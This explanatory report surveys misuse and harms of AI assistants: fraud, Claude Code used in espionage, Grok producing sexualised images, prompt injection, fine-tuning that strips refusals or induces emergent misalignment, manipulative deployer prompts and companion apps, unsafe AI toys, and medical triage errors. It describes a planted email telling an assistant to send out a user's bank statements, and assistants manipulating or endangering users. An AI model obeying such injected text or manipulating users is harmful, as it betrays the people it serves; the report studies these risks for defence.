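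| Type of fraud | Losses linked to AI | All reported losses | Share linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Impersonating a company's executives or suppliers by email | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and false friendship | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Fake job offers and applicants | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
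| Impersonating government officials | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

In an investment scam, criminals typically contact a victim through a message, advertisement or dating app, gain their trust and steer them to a fake trading site that shows invented profits. Victims discover the fraud when they try to withdraw their money. The FBI says chat software lets scammers run thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. Some scammers also use fake videos in which celebrities or executives appear to endorse the investment.

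AI-related losses are a small part of all investment fraud losses, and the FBI argues from this that many victims don't realise AI was involved. Victims probably do miss it often, since a well-written message doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it. But the small share could equally mean that most scammers don't use AI much. The figures also combine different technologies. They include $5 million lost to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. Scammers usually clone voices with specialised voice generators. The complaints therefore can't show how much fraud depends on general-purpose assistants.

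### Computer crime and espionage in the developers' own reports

Developers know more about this misuse than the police do, because they can read the conversations. Bengio and colleagues conclude from companies' security analyses that criminals and government-linked groups are using AI in real cyber operations, but warn that systematic data on criminal misuse is still limited.

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 and reported that November. The company attributed it, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a small number of cases.

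Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, and that people had stepped in for only four to six important decisions in each operation. Some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining didn't work, and some of its supposedly secret discoveries were public information, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

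Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and then threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

OpenAI and Google have mostly described less dramatic misuse. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024. It concluded that they were mainly adding AI to old methods to work faster, not gaining new kinds of attack from its models. In January 2025 Google reported that government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, largely for research, translation and help with code. By November it had also found malicious programs that consult a language model while running. One of them, which Russian state hackers had used against Ukraine, relied on a Chinese model that anyone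 can download.

These reports cover only misuse that the developers detected and chose to publish. Skilled groups that disguise their requests may never appear in them, nor will people who run a model on their own computers. Developers also have reasons to publish some cases over others, since a report of a disrupted attack makes the model look capable and the company look vigilant.

Outsiders can rarely check the details in these reports. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign because it left out the technical traces that would have let other companies look for the same attackers. Like the AI Incident Database, the reports can show that a kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is or whether it is more common with Claude than with Gemini.

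### Sexual images of real people: the Grok episode

Misuse is easiest to see when the assistant publishes its answers. Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply to posts on the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, many X users asked it to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Grok often complied, including for some photographs of children, and its replies were public, so the people pictured and everyone they knew could see them.

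The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok generated on X over 11 days were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to depict children. The research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images the group studied contained people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom appeared to be women. Google's Gemini classified 2% as 18 or younger.

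Neither figure counts victims. Some images showed invented people or users who had edited photographs of themselves, and software can easily misjudge a person's age. The estimate for children also rests on only about 100 images in the sample, based on the ratio of 23,000 to 4.6 million. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which makes an estimate sound like a confirmed minimum. The true number could be higher or lower, and not every sexualised image of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material. But even if the estimate were far too high, Grok would still have generated thousands of sexualised images of children in less than two weeks.

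xAI changed the feature in stages. On 9 January it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but let the rest continue. Less than a week later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block the generation of such images in countries where they were illegal. The fix was incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues later in January, it produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests in one round, even though the reporters had told it that the people did not consent.

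Regulators opened cases quickly but had decided little by the end of the year:

- In the UK, the communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open when Ofcom updated it on 14 October, without even a provisional decision. Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duty to protect people from illegal content. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.
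- The UK's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*
- The European Commission was still investigating X under the Digital Services Act in early December, as Vergnolle reports. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that same week.

During its investigation, Ofcom also found that some users without age verification could see pornography on X in certain circumstances. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom noted that the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, so the fix did not help the people in the altered photographs.

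Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new ban, because the law already requires large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. None of the three annual risk assessments X had published mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She reads the law as requiring X to include Grok, because Grok was either part of X or closely enough connected to it. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave an assistant out of their assessments. A ban is simpler to apply, though, because a regulator doesn't have to show that a company's assessment was inadequate.

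The case also shows how hard it is to separate misuse from harm by design. Users misused Grok by choosing the photographs and typing the requests. But xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode for generating racier content, and Vergnolle cites press reports that the team responsible for preventing major harms had only two or three people for most of 2025. She concludes that the company had removed safeguards or never built them. For about two weeks, many users on X only had to ask, whereas misuse elsewhere often involves working around a safeguard.

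### Prompt injection: when a stranger instructs the assistant

Unlike the earlier cases, where the user means harm, a prompt injection attack makes the user the victim. An outsider plants text in an email, web page or document, and an assistant that reads the text treats it as an instruction.

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to summarise her unread email, and one message, from a stranger, tells any AI that reads it to find her bank statements and send them to another address. A human secretary would find this suspicious. The assistant receives her request and the stranger's message as one sequence of words, with labels showing where each came from. Developers train models to follow the user and treat everything else as material to read, but this is a learned tendency, and a model sometimes follows instructions in the material instead.

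Ordinary software has less of this difficulty because programmers can keep commands separate from data. An assistant can't ignore every instruction in a document, because it is useful partly for acting on what it reads, such as an invoice that explains how to pay.

Researchers have found the weakness in widely used products. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. An outsider could have sent an employee an email that later caused Copilot to leak confidential information, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and said it had not affected any customers.

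Before releasing a version of Claude that can operate a web browser, Anthropic tested it with 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios. New protections reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model with stronger protections, and acknowledged that this was still a meaningful risk. At that rate, an attack on a page that 10,000 assistants read could still mislead about 100 of them. An attacker who can see which wording works may also do better over time.

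Since developers can't stop every attack, they also try to limit the damage from those that succeed. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that an attacker can steal data through an assistant only if it has three things at once: access to private information, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Removing any one prevents the theft. For example, an assistant that reads web pages might have no access to the user's email, or might need the user's approval before sending anything.

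Each restriction makes the assistant less useful, and approval works only if people read what they are approving. Someone who has clicked "allow" 50 times that day may not look closely at the next request. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

### Criminals' other tools, and help for defenders

Some researchers and companies think assistants add little to what criminals could already do. The evidence partly supports them. Human experts wrote phishing emails that worked as well as the AI's, and OpenAI found that malicious users mostly used AI to speed up what they already did. Refusing to help also achieves less when a criminal can turn to another model. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent models that anyone can download, were about as good at cyber tasks as the leading closed models from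 four to seven months earlier.

That gap still gives defenders some time. If a leading model can find a new type of flaw in January, software companies may have until summer to repair it before an equally capable model is available without enforceable safeguards. The delay helps only if companies use it to make repairs, so Aguirre and colleagues urge them to keep fixing known weaknesses.

Some developers apply the same argument when they decide whether to release a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, gave novices more help in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial had 20 participants, one of whom was a significant outlier, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. The developer concluded that neither model provides material uplift, but such a small trial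 could easily miss a real effect.

Comparing each new model only with the previous one can also hide a large cumulative increase in help, and a larger trial would not fix this. If each model gives 10% more help than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small difference, yet after ten releases the help has grown to 2.6 times its original level. A comparison with ordinary internet search, as in most uplift studies, would show the total increase.

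Defenders gain from the same abilities. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help its owner repair it, and Sperisen and colleagues caution that tests of attacks alone leave out this benefit. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to run them. But one scammer can write to thousands of people, each of whom has to recognise the message separately, so the benefits weren't necessarily three times the harm.

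The argument is strongest for computer security, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills and a blanket refusal would hurt both. It is weak for sexual images of real people. People could make such images with photo-editing software long before Grok, but it took skill and time. With Grok, they only had to type a sentence beneath someone's photograph. The person in the photograph can't use the same feature to defend themselves, and an assistant that refuses to make these images remains just as useful for almost everything else.

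## Businesses and agencies that build on an assistant

Many people use a general-purpose model through another organization's product, such as an insurer's website, a city's help page or a child's toy. That organization's decisions about the product can undo protections that work in ChatGPT or Claude, even if it intends no harm.

### How a general model becomes a product

A deployer usually reaches the developer's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the deployer's software send text to the model and receive a reply. If an insurer builds a customer-service bot this way, the bot keeps the model's refusal training, and the developer can still run classifiers on the traffic. But ChatGPT's age prediction, parental controls and safety alerts are part of the ChatGPT app, so a deployer that needs such features has to build its own.

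The insurer then writes a system prompt, which might tell the model to discuss only home insurance. Developers train their models to give these instructions more weight than the user's messages, so a narrow prompt can make the product safer than the general assistant. But a deployer who is only trying to get better answers can also write a prompt that weakens the model's safeguards by accident. CDT and Data & Society, two US non-profits, warned the government in 2024 that common prompting methods, such as showing the model sample answers, can make its safeguards less effective.

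Next, the insurer adds its documents. When a customer asks about a burst pipe, the software searches them for relevant passages and includes those in the model's input. This makes the answer more likely to be right, because the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. But the model can still misread a passage, and if the search finds last year's policy, the model may accurately report rules that no longer apply.

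Some deployers also fine-tune the model on their own examples, such as past replies from their staff. Unlike the other steps, this changes the model itself.

| Step | Protections that usually remain | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Access by API | Refusal training, the developer's classifiers and usage policy | Age checks, parental controls and alerts in the developer's app |
| System prompt | Refusal of the most dangerous requests | Caution that the prompt overrides or weakens |
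| Added documents | Safeguards against harmful requests | Accuracy, if the documents are out of date or contain a prompt injection |
| Fine-tuning | The developer's classifiers and usage policy, if the model still runs on its computers | Some or most of the refusal training |
| New audience | The same safeguards as before | Any assurance that they suit the people using the product |

### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

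If a deployer fine-tunes a model on examples that include no refusals, the model's tendency to refuse may weaken as a side effect, because nothing in the training preserves it.

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, on a public collection of harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully then rose from about 5% to more than 30%.

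In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on questions the researchers had selected, whereas the original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples had asked for flawed code to teach a class, so the flaws alone did not explain it. OpenAI researchers later reported that training on a few hundred examples of good answers could largely reverse this kind of damage.

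Microsoft researchers tested 15 downloadable models in a study published in February 2026. After a very small amount of further training designed to remove refusals, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered 93% of harmful requests, up from 13%.

These percentages come from different tests, so they can't show whether newer models lose more of their safeguards than older ones. The Microsoft researchers were also trying to remove the safeguards, which few insurers would try to do. The 2023 experiment is closer to ordinary business use, but the model it tested is long out of date.

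OpenAI screens the data that customers submit for fine-tuning, but a screen for harmful content won't catch a harmless dataset that happens to weaken the model's refusals. To find out whether refusals have weakened, a deployer has to repeat the safety tests on the fine-tuned model. CDT and Data & Society want developers to warn their customers about this and to provide tools for the tests.

### What each company doesn't know

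The developer usually doesn't know who is using a deployer's product, and the deployer may not know where the model's safeguards are weak.

For this reason, a developer's own tests may not predict the risks of a finished product. CDT and Data & Society give the example of sycophancy, which might be a sensible measure of how well a model could manipulate people but is much less relevant if the deployer uses the model only to set reminders.

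A product can also introduce problems that don't exist in the model. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the US consumer group PIRG (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), describes a children's robot called Miko 3 that wakes when a child says "Hey Miko". It sometimes misheard this as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and older, and started talking about the game, even with the user's age set to 5. The developer of the language model couldn't have found this fault by testing the model with typed questions, because the error occurred before the model received any text.

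### Careless deployment: New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners understand its rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on the city's web pages for businesses. In March 2024 The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, reported that the chatbot was telling people to break the law. The chatbot wrongly said that landlords didn't have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash.

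These answers were polite replies to ordinary questions, so they contained nothing for a classifier to block. Microsoft could not be expected to check every city's rules on tips. The city was much better placed to check its own, since its lawyers could have written a few hundred common questions and compared the chatbot's answers with the law before launch.

The city instead kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings that answers might be wrong. Mayor Eric Adams defended the release as a normal way to find and fix problems in new technology. That argument is weaker for a government website than for a new app, because people reasonably expect a city to know its own laws. A warning also gives a shop owner little help, because if she has to check every answer against the official page, she could have started there. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut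 the chatbot down.

The Markup's tests don't show how many owners followed the advice, or how many tenants and workers lost out. A Canadian case does show a small loss. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount for bereaved travellers afterwards. Air Canada refused his claim because its policy didn't allow this. In 2024 a tribunal ordered it to pay him C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so it may not have used a large language model. But the mistake was the same, since the chatbot contradicted the company's web page and nobody had noticed.

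### A changed audience: chatbots in children's toys

Several companies sell stuffed animals and small robots that use commercial language models to talk to children. Murray and colleagues bought four of them in 2025, some marketed for children as young as 3. They could fully test only three, because the fourth couldn't stay connected to the internet. At least three of the four appeared to use OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT.

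In short conversations, the toys usually avoided questions about sex, drugs and violence or told the user to ask an adult. The researchers then tried conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the company FoloToy, discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up ones the researchers hadn't mentioned. It also told them where to find knives, pills and matches. The bear was using GPT-4o, its default model.

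The other two toys did better. Miko 3 remembered almost nothing from one message to the next, so its conversations had little chance to drift. Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio (unrelated to xAI's assistant), stayed within its limits even in long conversations. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its toy may run on technology similar to the bear's. If it does, the difference probably came from the toymaker's own safeguards.

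The researchers were adults who raised sexual topics on purpose, sometimes persistently, and they accept that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions. Their tests can't measure how often children hear such answers, but they show that a toymaker could check its product with a few brief questions and miss a serious fault.

OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days for breaking its policies. FoloToy also temporarily stopped selling the bear. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) covers January tests of three other toys, including Miko 3, with the user's age set between 6 and 13. Common Sense Media judged 27% of the toys' answers inappropriate for children.

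PIRG tested seven toys for its next report, in November 2026. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), two of them, a panda from GoLabs and a bunny from Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous items. Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Alilo's bunny had also failed PIRG's tests a year earlier, and the company had told NBC News that it was conducting a detailed review. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, so a toymaker can evidently fix this problem within a year. But nothing had forced Alilo to fix the bunny before continuing to sell it.

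*AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's have since withdrawn the toys PIRG flagged. More than 155 child safety groups and experts want Amazon and eBay to suspend all chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. The groups and experts found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's US site. Many of the listings promoted the toys for children as young as 3 but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. Amazon replied that it requires sellers to follow the law and eBay replied that it keeps its policies under review, but neither promised a suspension.

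California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 867* (2026) became law on 10 September. Until 1 January 2031, it bans companies from making or selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, according to Kantra's *California moves to ban AI chatbot toys for kids under 16* (2026). Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objects that an amended version of the bill defined toys broadly enough to include tutoring tools, and that a ban only postpones the question of how to make these products safe.

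The objection has some force, since the ban treats the repaired teddy bear and the bunny alike. But a regulator that wanted to tell them apart would need reliable tests and would have to repeat them whenever a toymaker changed the model. The long-term effects of a talking companion on a three-year-old are also unknown, however good its filters are.

### Deployers that turn a model against their own users

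A deployer can also cause harm on purpose. It writes the system prompt, which users normally can't see, so it can give the model an aim that conflicts with the users' own.

Xiao Zhan and colleagues at King's College London tested this in 2025. They wrote system prompts that told chatbots to collect personal information, then had 502 people talk to either one of those chatbots or an ordinary one. The chatbots told to collect information obtained up to 12.5 times as much as the ordinary ones. The most effective approach was to offer sympathy and share stories of the chatbot's own, and people saw little risk in talking to a chatbot that did this. Someone who watches only for intrusive questions could easily miss such a chatbot.

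Another 2025 experiment measured the effect on people's choices. Sahand Sabour and colleagues asked 233 people to make financial and emotional decisions with an assistant's help. Some assistants had hidden instructions to steer people towards a harmful option.

| Type of decision | Moved towards a harmful option, neutral assistant | Moved towards a harmful option, manipulative assistant |
|---|---|---|
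| Financial | 35.8% | 62.3% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% |

Giving the assistant a list of established psychological tactics didn't increase the effect, which suggests a deployer would need no special expertise. However, the decisions were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money.

Commercial products already use some manipulative tactics. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied 1,200 goodbyes on popular AI companion apps and found that the chatbot answered 37% of them with tactics such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with 3,300 adults, such replies increased activity after a goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment.

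Murray and colleagues saw something similar in a toy. When a researcher asked Miko 3 whether he could go, the robot showed a scared expression, shook from side to side and suggested another activity. Neither study establishes that a company ordered this behaviour. A model might have learned it from fiction, or a deployer might have rewarded whatever kept people talking without asking why it worked. The effect on the user is the same, but only a company that knew about the behaviour could have deliberately misused the model.

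Developers try to limit what a deployer can order. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, for example, allow a business to restrict its topics or give it a different name, but not to turn it against its users' basic interests. Such a rule works best when the conflict is obvious from the prompt, but an instruction to ask customers about their family and finances could come from a fraudster or an honest financial adviser.

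### How developers police their customers

Developers rely mainly on usage policies. OpenAI told PIRG that its policy requires deployers to keep minors safe and protect them from graphic sexual or violent content. OpenAI also offers deployers tools for detecting harmful material and monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether deployers have to use these tools.

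For a March 2026 report, PIRG tested what AI companies ask at sign-up. Landymore writes in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that acted like a child's teddy bear on three platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. The platforms were Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Anthropic's question therefore didn't stop PIRG from building the product, although it might help Anthropic decide which accounts to watch.

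Rules that look strict can have little effect if nobody checks whether developers follow them. Google forbids developers from using its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys for sale that claimed to run on Gemini. Some of those claims may be false, since toymakers have a reason to advertise a famous model. According to da Costa's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, PIRG also found more than 20 toys that apparently used OpenAI's models.

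Spending 15 minutes vetting each of the two million businesses that OpenAI's models reach would take 500,000 hours. But a developer could ask every business one yes-or-no question about children and review only those that answer yes. If one in 1,000 did, the reviews would take about 500 hours. Some businesses would lie, but a false answer would at least give the developer a clear reason to close the account later.

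Suspension is the strongest penalty. In January 2024, OpenAI removed the account of a company that had built a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, because OpenAI's rules prohibited political campaigning and impersonation without consent. The FoloToy suspension is the best-known case involving children. Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the terms of that suspension. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was investigating whether Alilo was using its API.

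Before both suspensions, press coverage or outside tests had already drawn attention to the product. OpenAI may well suspend other deployers without announcing it, so we can't tell from these cases how much it finds by itself. But they suggest that a deployer is less likely to be suspended if nobody has publicly tested its product.

It's also hard to tell whether a suspension lasts. By March 2026 FoloToy was again advertising an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, while OpenAI said FoloToy's access was still revoked. FoloToy may have been making a false claim, or it may have returned through another account. Either way, parents could not find out which model the bear used.

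### Models that a developer cannot withdraw

Landymore mentions that FoloToy could also have been using one of OpenAI's downloadable models. Once a deployer has copied such a model to its own computers, the developer can't read the conversations, update the safeguards or cut off access. The developer can still write licence terms and sue anyone it discovers breaking them.

Deployers have good reasons to choose downloadable models. A clinic can keep patients' messages on its own machines, and a bank can test one version thoroughly and keep using it without the risk that the developer will change it. But deployers also take on work that the developer would otherwise do. CDT and Data & Society praise Meta and Google for publishing safety guides and filtering tools alongside their downloadable models. These are useful, but careless deployers can ignore them.

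Developers may be able to build in some protections that are harder to remove. In August 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported filtering material about biological threats out of the data they used to train models. The models learned little about the subject even after extensive further training on it, although they could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt. Filtering is best suited to rare technical knowledge. It would be very hard to remove everyday knowledge, such as where families keep their knives, and still have a useful model.

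Other companies can sometimes act when the developer can't. Many deployers pay a hosting company to run downloadable models for them, and the host can close their accounts. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues count such hosts as providers alongside the original developers, because they too make the model available to others. Retailers can stop selling a toy regardless of which model it uses. Neither hosts nor retailers can do much about a deployer that runs the model on its own machines and sells directly to the public.

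### Whether duties belong with developers or deployers

R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research on toys, argues that developers leave child safety to companies they haven't vetted. She finds it inconsistent for a developer to consider its own chatbot unsuitable for young children but let anyone with a credit card build a children's product on the same technology. OpenAI responds that its rules apply to every deployer, and that it runs classifiers to protect minors and acts against violators.

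The best argument for putting duties on developers is that one improvement to a model can reach every product built on it. If a model's safeguards weaken in long conversations, it makes little sense for hundreds of toymakers to discover this separately, and a small company may never discover it. Developers also have more staff and money than most of their customers.

Raman and colleagues argue that deployers should take more of the responsibility. They write about fairness but consider safety similar, because both depend on how people use a model. Telling someone where to find a knife is helpful in a cooking app and dangerous in a toy for a three-year-old. They oppose requiring developers to meet fixed targets across all uses, because a developer can't guarantee a good result in settings it has never seen. They want deployers to test the finished product and share information about its users,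 and developers to disclose whom they supply.

The cases support this division. New York could have checked answers about its own laws more easily than Microsoft could. The teddy bear failed because the model's safeguards faded and the toymaker hadn't tested for that, so either the model's developer or the toymaker could have prevented the failure. Some new laws place duties on whoever runs the product. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes one that requires operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits.

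Developers would probably have less reason to find and disclose their models' weaknesses if deployers bore all the responsibility. If developers bore it all, they might refuse every customer with a product for children, including makers of the language-learning tools that Murray and colleagues consider promising.

Cross and Raman's group both want developers to know more about their customers. Cross says that if she ran an AI company, she would at least want a list of every customer who plans to make a product for children. Businesses may object to publishing such a list because it would reveal their plans to competitors. A regulator could keep the list confidential, but parents would still have to trust the label on the box.

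## Health advice from an assistant

People can get medical advice from a chatbot even if no company has built a medical product. They can describe a rash to ChatGPT as easily as ask for a recipe. Health is therefore a common example of a serious use that, at least at first, nobody designed or tested an assistant for.

### How a chatbot came to give medical advice

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). In January the figure was 230 million.

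Surveys differ widely on how many American adults use AI for their health. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, cite a Gallup poll in which one in four used AI tools for health advice. In Rock Health's *Doctor Who?*, 32% used chatbots for health information, double the share a year earlier. In a survey for OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), three in five had used AI for their health or healthcare in the past three months. That wording could include someone who only wanted help with an insurance claim, which may explain part of the gap. Even one in four would be more than 60 million adults.

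Developers tell users that an assistant doesn't replace a doctor, but the answers themselves now rarely include this warning, so people who never open a help page may not see it. In 2025 Sonali Sharma and colleagues reported that medical disclaimers appeared in about 26% of language models' answers to health questions in 2022 and in under 1% by 2025.

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. A company that sells software to diagnose heart disease generally has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it works. A general-purpose assistant has no specific medical purpose to review, so ChatGPT reached millions of patients without that review.

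The distinction became harder to maintain in January 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and wellness apps. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* notes that Anthropic followed four days later with Claude for Healthcare, which can also connect to records. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but also says that physicians helped shape how urgently the product encourages people to see a clinician, which is close to triage.

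US regulators were loosening their approach at the time. Hooper Lundy (2026), a law firm, reports that the FDA updated its guidance on wellness devices and on software that supports clinical decisions the day before OpenAI's launch. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said companies could offer software "simply providing information" without FDA regulation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA*. The exemption applies only if companies don't market the software as medical-grade.

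*AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, calls the name "ChatGPT Health" misleading and argues that a company can't escape regulation just by stating what its product is for. If intended use depended only on the company's description, two identical products could face different rules because one company worded its description more carefully.

In July OpenAI opened the feature to all adult users in the US and stopped confining it to a separate part of the app. Early testers held more than 70% of their health conversations outside that space, often because a health question came up while they were doing something else, such as planning meals. ChatGPT can now use a person's records in any conversation, with permission. This is more convenient, but it makes it harder to say which part of ChatGPT a regulator would have to approve.

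### What gets lost between the person and the model

A model can know a lot of medicine and still be of little help to a patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each participant imagined being the patient and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge.

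Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, but only 43% of their choices were correct, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

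The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models could identify a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had all the facts, but when a person described the problem, they mentioned one in about 69% of cases, averaged across the three models. People then included a relevant condition in their final answer in fewer than 35% of cases.

The first loss came partly from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out important facts. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would usually have asked for the missing details. The models also made mistakes. Two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

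The second loss came after the model had replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. A list of possible causes is useful to a doctor who can examine the patient and rule some out, but most patients can't do that.

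Common tests missed the problem. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while the people using them scored below 20%. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. A developer relying on either test would have been too confident in its product.

The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or think less clearly. The data also date from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. No one seems to have published a repeat of this trial with the leading models of late 2026.

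Newer models probably give better answers. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared replies to health questions and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant above those from other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access. They also found the model less likely to miss warning signs or fail to ask for information it needed. Better questions could draw out details that people would otherwise omit. But OpenAI's comparison measured the quality of written answers, and Bean and colleagues found that people often failed to use correct answers they received.

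### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health product soon after its launch. They wrote 30 medical situations in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They then presented each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variations, for example by changing the patient's race or sex, or by adding a relative who played down the symptoms.

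ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers each time: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Of its 960 answers, 64 concerned clear emergencies. In 33 of those (52%), it advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It was too cautious with people who could safely have stayed at home, advising 65% of them to see a doctor, but it sent none of them to the emergency department.

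The 52% figure, which attracted a lot of attention, comes from only two illnesses. These were a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one answer, ChatGPT Health correctly identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but concluded that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure.

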